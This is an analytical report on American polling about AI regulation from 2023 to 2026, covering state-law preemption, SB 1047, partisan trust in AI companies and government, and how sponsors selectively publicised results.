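Opposition to blocking state AI laws stays between 52% and 59%, though the pollsters, samples and questions differ. Support varies much more, from 18% to 35%, so the ratio of opposition to support is unreliable. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, reported opposition of three to one, while the Demand Progress figures come to about three to two. The institute gave respondents no arguments for either side and offered a "not sure" option, which about a quarter of them chose. Every sponsor in the table opposed preemption, and a group in favour of it might have found wording that produced a closer result. TechNet never published a question that made clear states would lose the power to legislate.

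Support could also look far more lopsided when people were asked whether they agreed with a slogan. In the Common Sense Media poll, 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", while 59% opposed the ban itself.

Republicans leaned against a ban on state AI laws less firmly than Democrats did. In the Common Sense Media poll, they opposed the moratorium by 50% to 31%. In November, the Institute for Family Studies found that 43% of Trump voters opposed adding a ban to the defence bill, 25% supported it and 32% were unsure. Kamala Harris voters opposed it by 70% to 14%. The institute claimed "majorities across parties" in its summary, which is wrong for Trump voters, of whom only a plurality were opposed.

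### State bills on AI safety

Polls on SB 1047, a California bill, had diverged in the same way in 2024. The bill would have required companies building advanced AI models to test them for safety, and made the companies liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. No poll on the bill by Data for Progress or Morning Consult was found, but in other firms' polls support ranged from 28% to 80%.

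The lowest support for SB 1047 appears in Rosenblatt (2024), *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a memo for the polling firm Bold Decision that names no client. In August the firm told 1,005 likely voters that the bill could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question gave no argument in favour, and 28% supported the bill while 46% opposed it. The highest support appears in Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), about a poll that a co-sponsor of the bill paid for. That poll surveyed registered voters across the country, most of whom lived outside California.

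The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), the advocacy group that favours caution, gave respondents both sides' arguments. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% in favour and 20% against in July, with Republicans in favour by 44% to 33%. After complaints about its earlier polling, the group wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely California voters were in favour and 25% against in September. This is the best of the estimates because support held up even though a critic of the bill helped write the question.

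Californians' views on who should regulate AI also depended on the alternative offered. When Bold Decision asked where AI policy is "best addressed", 51% said the federal level and 25% said the state level. In the poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only federal regulation. Many people evidently prefer that Congress act but do not want their state to wait for it.

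The much-quoted figure of 84% support for New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models, comes from Beacon Research, not from Morning Consult or Data for Progress. Beacon interviewed 1,002 registered voters online in May 2025. *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025), an article marked as sponsored content, reports support of 87% among Democrats and 82% among Republicans but does not give the wording of the question. The breakdown by race is odd because 90% of white, 97% of Black and 79% of Hispanic voters were in favour, so the total could be as low as 84% only if support among everyone else was far lower.

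### What sponsors and lawmakers did with the numbers

In June, TechNet (2025) publicised the 76% and left out the 71% from earlier in the same survey. It did say that voters had answered "after hearing about options for regulating AI development", but they had heard a list of arguments for only one option. In its November release, TechNet (2025) omitted even that description and reported only that 75% wanted "a single national AI policy". According to the release's subheading, Americans preferred Congress, "Not Individual States or Other Entities", to lead, but the survey question offered Congress (49%), the president (17%) and "someone else" (14%) as answers, not the states. In an Echelon Insights poll that did compare Congress with the states, 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI, according to Public Citizen's collection of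 polls.

TechNet also said that 68% thought state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI. But the statement respondents agreed with was about "national security standards", which few people would expect local governments to set.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026) announced that voters wanted states to be able to regulate AI "by a two-to-one margin". This is accurate, as the result was 57% to 24%, slightly more than two to one, though the release omitted the 18% who were unsure. The group also said that 45% believed AI would make the economy worse, but those people had only disagreed that AI would improve it.

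Demand Progress used its poll to press Democratic leaders in Congress. Its *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet, a New Poll Finds* reports that 70% of Democrats and 79% of independents wanted those leaders to oppose preemption. But the pollster asked that question only of people who had called themselves Democrats. The "independents" must be respondents it also classed as independent on some other measure, so they do not represent independent voters in general.

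No example was found of a lawmaker citing the TechNet or Tech Oversight Project polls. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the Institute for Family Studies' article on its June poll, but the quoted passage is about state laws on AI-made pornography and contains no polling figures. Lawmakers also had reasons besides the polls to oppose the moratorium. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that most Republican governors had signed a letter against it. When Common Sense Media celebrated the Senate vote, it cited its finding that nearly three quarters of Americans wanted both state and federal government involved, but conceded that the moratorium had looked likely to survive only hours earlier. Public opinion cannot have changed in those hours, so the polls do not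 explain why the vote was so one-sided.

The dispute continued into 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) had already polled 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district and 637 in Trahan's, and published the results with an attack on the draft for replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling". In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the November midterms, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was possible.

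## Trust in AI companies and the change in party differences, 2023 to 2026

By 2026, most Americans had little confidence in either AI companies or the government to regulate AI. It is hard to trace how this came about because pollsters seldom repeated a question word for word, though Morning Consult did so in a series for a university and in its daily tracking of brands.

### The Stevens Institute surveys, 2021 to 2024

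Morning Consult surveyed about 2,200 adults for Stevens Institute of Technology in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and repeated many of the questions in April 2023 and February 2024. The results are in Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), *TechPulse 2023* (2023) and *TechPulse 2024* (2024).

| Share of adults who | September 2021 | April 2023 | February 2024 |
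| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think AI is well regulated | 37% | 32% | 28% |
| Think AI is not well regulated | 37% | 43% | 55% |
| Trust the civilian government to use AI responsibly | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| Trust U.S. corporations to use AI responsibly | 41% | 35% | 35% |
| Think governments are likely to misuse AI | 69% | 66% | 74% |

The share who thought AI was not well regulated grew by 18 points, while the shares answering "well regulated" and "don't know" each fell by 9. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than 3 points. Most respondents who said AI was not well regulated probably meant that there were too few rules, not that the rules were clumsy, because there were few federal rules in 2024.

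Trust in government did not grow with this dissatisfaction. In 2023 Morning Consult also asked adults whom they trusted to develop and oversee standards for regulating AI. The federal government was trusted by 30%, companies that develop AI by 38%, and standards organisations such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers by 47%.

*Stevens TechPulse Report reveals increased pessimism about AI's impact on everyday life* (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2023) found that the share of respondents who thought AI's positives outweighed its negatives in everyday life fell from 48% in 2021 to 38% in 2023. It called this "a stark reversal". The fall was large, but opinion had not reversed, since 36% took the negative view in 2023 and the positive side was still level or slightly ahead.

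### Averaging trust over ten brands

Morning Consult's own series comes from its daily interviews about thousands of brands. Respondents say whether they trust each brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", or that they have no opinion (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). The industry score is the average net trust of ten brands: Gemini, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Meta AI, Character.AI, Microsoft Copilot, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Apple Intelligence. It rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026.

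These brands can have positive scores without most people trusting them. In March and April 2026, an average of 25% of adults trusted each brand, 17% distrusted it and 58% had no opinion. People without an opinion count as zero, so a brand's score can change just because more people have heard of it. For example, if 60% of those with an opinion trust a brand and the share with an opinion grows from 30% to 50%, net trust rises from 6 points to 10, even if nobody who already had an opinion changes it. Some of the rise during 2025 may have happened this way, since more people were using chatbots. The fall after October is harder to explain unless opinions got worse.

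The score also depends on which brands are listed. xAI counts as much as Meta AI, though 80% had no opinion on xAI and only 32% had none on Meta AI. Gemini gained 6 points of net trust in the year to April 2026, while the other nine brands lost an average of 2.2 points. Gemini and Copilot may benefit from their owners' reputations. According to the Institute for Public Relations, 52% of adults trusted big technology firms such as Google and Microsoft in April 2023, 14 points more than trusted "AI companies".

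AI companies score much lower when voters are asked about them as a group. In November 2025, a month after the brand average peaked at 12, Demand Progress asked likely voters whether they trusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety". 12% did and 70% did not, a net score of −58. Prioritizing safety is a stricter test than doing the right thing, and voters can answer the safety question without knowing any of the industry's brands.

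Trust in AI itself fell too. The share of adults who did not trust it at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, even though chatbot use had risen from 31% to 49% in the two years to April 2026. Laughlin's heading for this result, "Nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI", combines that 36% with the 27% who said they trusted AI a little.

### How the parties changed places

In April 2023, 47% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans trusted AI companies. By April 2026, in Laughlin's monthly series on the ten brands, net trust was 7.4 among Democrats and about 18 among Republicans. The size of the swing can't be calculated from these figures, because the first pair are shares of people who trusted the whole industry and the second are net trust in particular brands. But Republicans did become the more trusting party, apparently before mid-2025. Their net trust was already near 18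 then, while Democratic net trust peaked at a little above 12 in October.

Laughlin also includes a table for March and April 2026 combined, in which Democrats score 10.9, independents 5.9 and Republicans 18.8. Laughlin does not explain why Democrats score higher in the table than in the monthly series. Republicans lead Democrats by about 11 points in the series and 8 in the table.

Pew Research Center's surveys are a better test, because Pew put the same questions to both parties in 2024 and 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives the shares with little or no confidence, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it:

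| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

In 2024, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to lack confidence in AI companies, so the Democratic lead that Morning Consult found in 2023 had either disappeared or depended on the wording of its question. By 2026, Democrats were 12 points more likely to lack confidence. The national total does not show this change because it was 59% in both 2024 and 2026.

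Other polls found similar party differences. In May 2026, Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reported that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. However, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group, although Republicans were still the most likely to trust businesses to do so.

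The gap is also modest by American standards. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, pessimists about AI outnumbered optimists in both parties. Among Democrats, 47% expected AI to have a bad effect on the country over ten years and 12% expected a good one, compared with 35% and 23% of Republicans. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, found the "relative lack of partisan polarization" striking because the parties disagreed about almost everything else.

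### Possible reasons for the reversal

The change of administration probably explains most of the change in party differences in trust in government, since people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. Between 2024, under Biden, and 2026, under Trump, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose by 20 points, while the share of Republicans fell by 9. In the Stevens survey of 2021, also under Biden, 52% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans trusted the civilian government to use AI responsibly.

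Trust in companies moved less, and its link to the presidency is less direct. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may have reassured some Republicans. Democrats may equally have come to see the companies as Trump's allies. But Democratic trust in the ten brands peaked nine months after Trump took office, so the election cannot be the whole explanation. Laughlin connects the later decline with bad news in late 2025 about the spread of deepfakes, mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and layoffs that large technology companies attributed to AI. Republicans saw the same news, so it must have worried Democrats more. The Axios poll offers some support for this, since 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

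The make-up of the parties explains little. Axios points out that younger voters lean left, and in Laughlin's table members of Generation Z have a net trust of 4.1, compared with 17.7 for millennials. But even if Generation Z's share of Democrats were 10 points higher than its share of Republicans, the resulting party gap would be only about 1.4 points. Education should have made Democrats more trusting than Republicans, because college graduates trust AI brands more and are more likely to be Democrats. Democrats are also at least as familiar with the technology. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that 27.8% of them used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans.

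Democrats may also have had more trust to lose. In 2021 they were more likely than Republicans to trust almost every institution Morning Consult listed, including corporations (51% to 38%) and social media companies (41% to 24%). Their greater trust in AI companies in 2023 may have been part of this general pattern and had little to do with AI.

### Distrust of the regulator

In May 2026 Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. AI companies had a net score of −14, large technology companies −18, state and local government −22 and the federal government −28. Overall, respondents gave positive scores only to themselves, their families and their friends. AI companies scored +11 among those earning over $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000.

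That question is about the government's own use of AI, and someone could dislike federal agencies running chatbots while still wanting them to regulate the companies. But trust in the government to regulate AI is also low. In Pew's 2026 survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In the December 2025 poll for the Tech Oversight Project, 36% of registered voters trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI "in a way that protects the public", and 55% trusted it not a lot or not at all. The question came after the one on Trump's order, so many respondents were probably giving their opinion of Trump.

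Campaigners have nevertheless treated distrust of the companies as a demand for government action. Public Citizen wrote in April 2026 of a "strong and consistent demand" for a crackdown on AI. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, described a "public mandate" for government to protect Americans and level the playing field. Voters who trust neither the companies nor the government might still want strict rules, or might fear that officials would enforce them badly or in favour of friends. Pollsters cannot tell from questions about trust which view a respondent holds.

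People who distrust the government may still want it to act on AI. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% in the same poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. At a minimum, nearly half of adults must have held both views.

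Agreement is weaker on who should act. Public Citizen's collection includes a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI, but only one in ten thought the president should regulate it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans saw an advantage for Democrats or Republicans on the issue, and an NBC News poll in March, covered by The Washington Times (2026), found that voters did not trust either party to handle it. Outside testing might suit people who doubt both companies and officials. In a September 2025 Gallup poll that Public Citizen also cites, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products for safety.

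### Data for Progress on the economy

Data for Progress posted *Voters Increasingly Think Artificial Intelligence Will Hurt the Economy* on 4 March 2026. Its main results, as given in Public Citizen's memo, were that 46% of voters in February thought AI would probably hurt the economy, up nine points from December 2025, and 28% thought it would help, down eight points. The two groups had been almost equal in size in December.

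| Poll | Hurt the economy | Help the economy | Equal effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data for Progress, December 2025 | 37% | 36% | – |
| Data for Progress, February 2026 | 46% | 28% | – |
| Economist/YouGov, February 2026 | 45% | 17% | 24% |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 38% | 19% | 26% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 42% | 27% | – |

The comparison figures for YouGov come from *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026), those for Annenberg from its topline, and those for Fox News from *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026). These figures make the February result credible. Pessimists lead in every poll, and the share expecting AI to help is lowest in the two polls that offered an option for an equal effect, which probably attracted some mild optimists.

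The rise is less certain because "increasingly" describes a change between two polls taken two months apart. Data for Progress (2026) interviewed 1,251 likely voters for another AI survey that March. If its December and February samples were about that size, chance could explain a change of about 4 points but probably not one of 9. No other pollster in the table has a December result, so none can confirm how fast opinion moved. Gallup asked a broader question and found a slower change in the same direction. The share saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

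### The argument over one-sided readings

Politico's *Americans hate AI. Which party will benefit?* (December 2025) described Democratic pollsters, consultants and officials who wanted their party to oppose AI "without reservations". Levitz (2025) replied in Vox, in *What the public really thinks about AI*, that these Democrats were relying on "a skewed reading of public opinion data". He accepted that voters were anxious and wanted regulation, but denied that they hated AI. In a December survey by Navigator, a left-leaning pollster, 49% had a favourable view of AI and 41% an unfavourable one. Only 7% named it among their top five issues. Gallup had found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have the most advanced AI.

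Levitz also objected to how progressives used a Pew result. Politico had cited Pew's finding that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, and the liberal commentator Josh Marshall took this to mean that AI was almost universally loathed. Levitz pointed out that only 35% expected a negative effect. He slightly overstated his case by saying the other two thirds expected a positive or neutral effect, since that group also includes anyone who was unsure.

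James and Elbaum compared answers to identical questions that Echelon Insights asked in July 2023 and August 2025. They found that voters had become both more hopeful about AI and more open to regulating it, so support for regulating AI is poor evidence of hostility toward it.

No progressive group seems to have answered Levitz directly. The closest to a reply is a New Republic article about a poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters by Working Families Power, a progressive group. The article urged Democrats to take up the issue because 73% were concerned that AI would cause job losses and 58% thought it would hurt working-class families. But Levitz had already accepted that most voters feared for jobs, citing a poll in which 71% did. He doubted that they rejected AI altogether or would base their votes on it.

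Criticism also came from the other side of the regulatory debate. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, attacked the Blue Rose report that had claimed a mandate. It called the survey a Democratic messaging document, noting that the last slide identified the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats", and accused it of forcing respondents into false choices, for instance over help for workers. The charge about purpose is fair, and message tests, like other informed questions, are weak evidence of what voters had wanted beforehand. However, a pollster's politics is evidently not enough to predict which side its results will help. Levitz had used an earlier Blue Rose result, in which 40% of the public were optimistic about AI and 36% pessimistic, to show that the public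 was not hostile to it.

Opinion then moved towards the progressives' account. In NBC's March 2026 poll, 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively, though the question may have differed from Navigator's. Levitz had expected hostility to grow if AI caused mass unemployment or a financial crash, but it grew even though neither happened. But 52% of adults in Gallup's 2026 survey still thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good.
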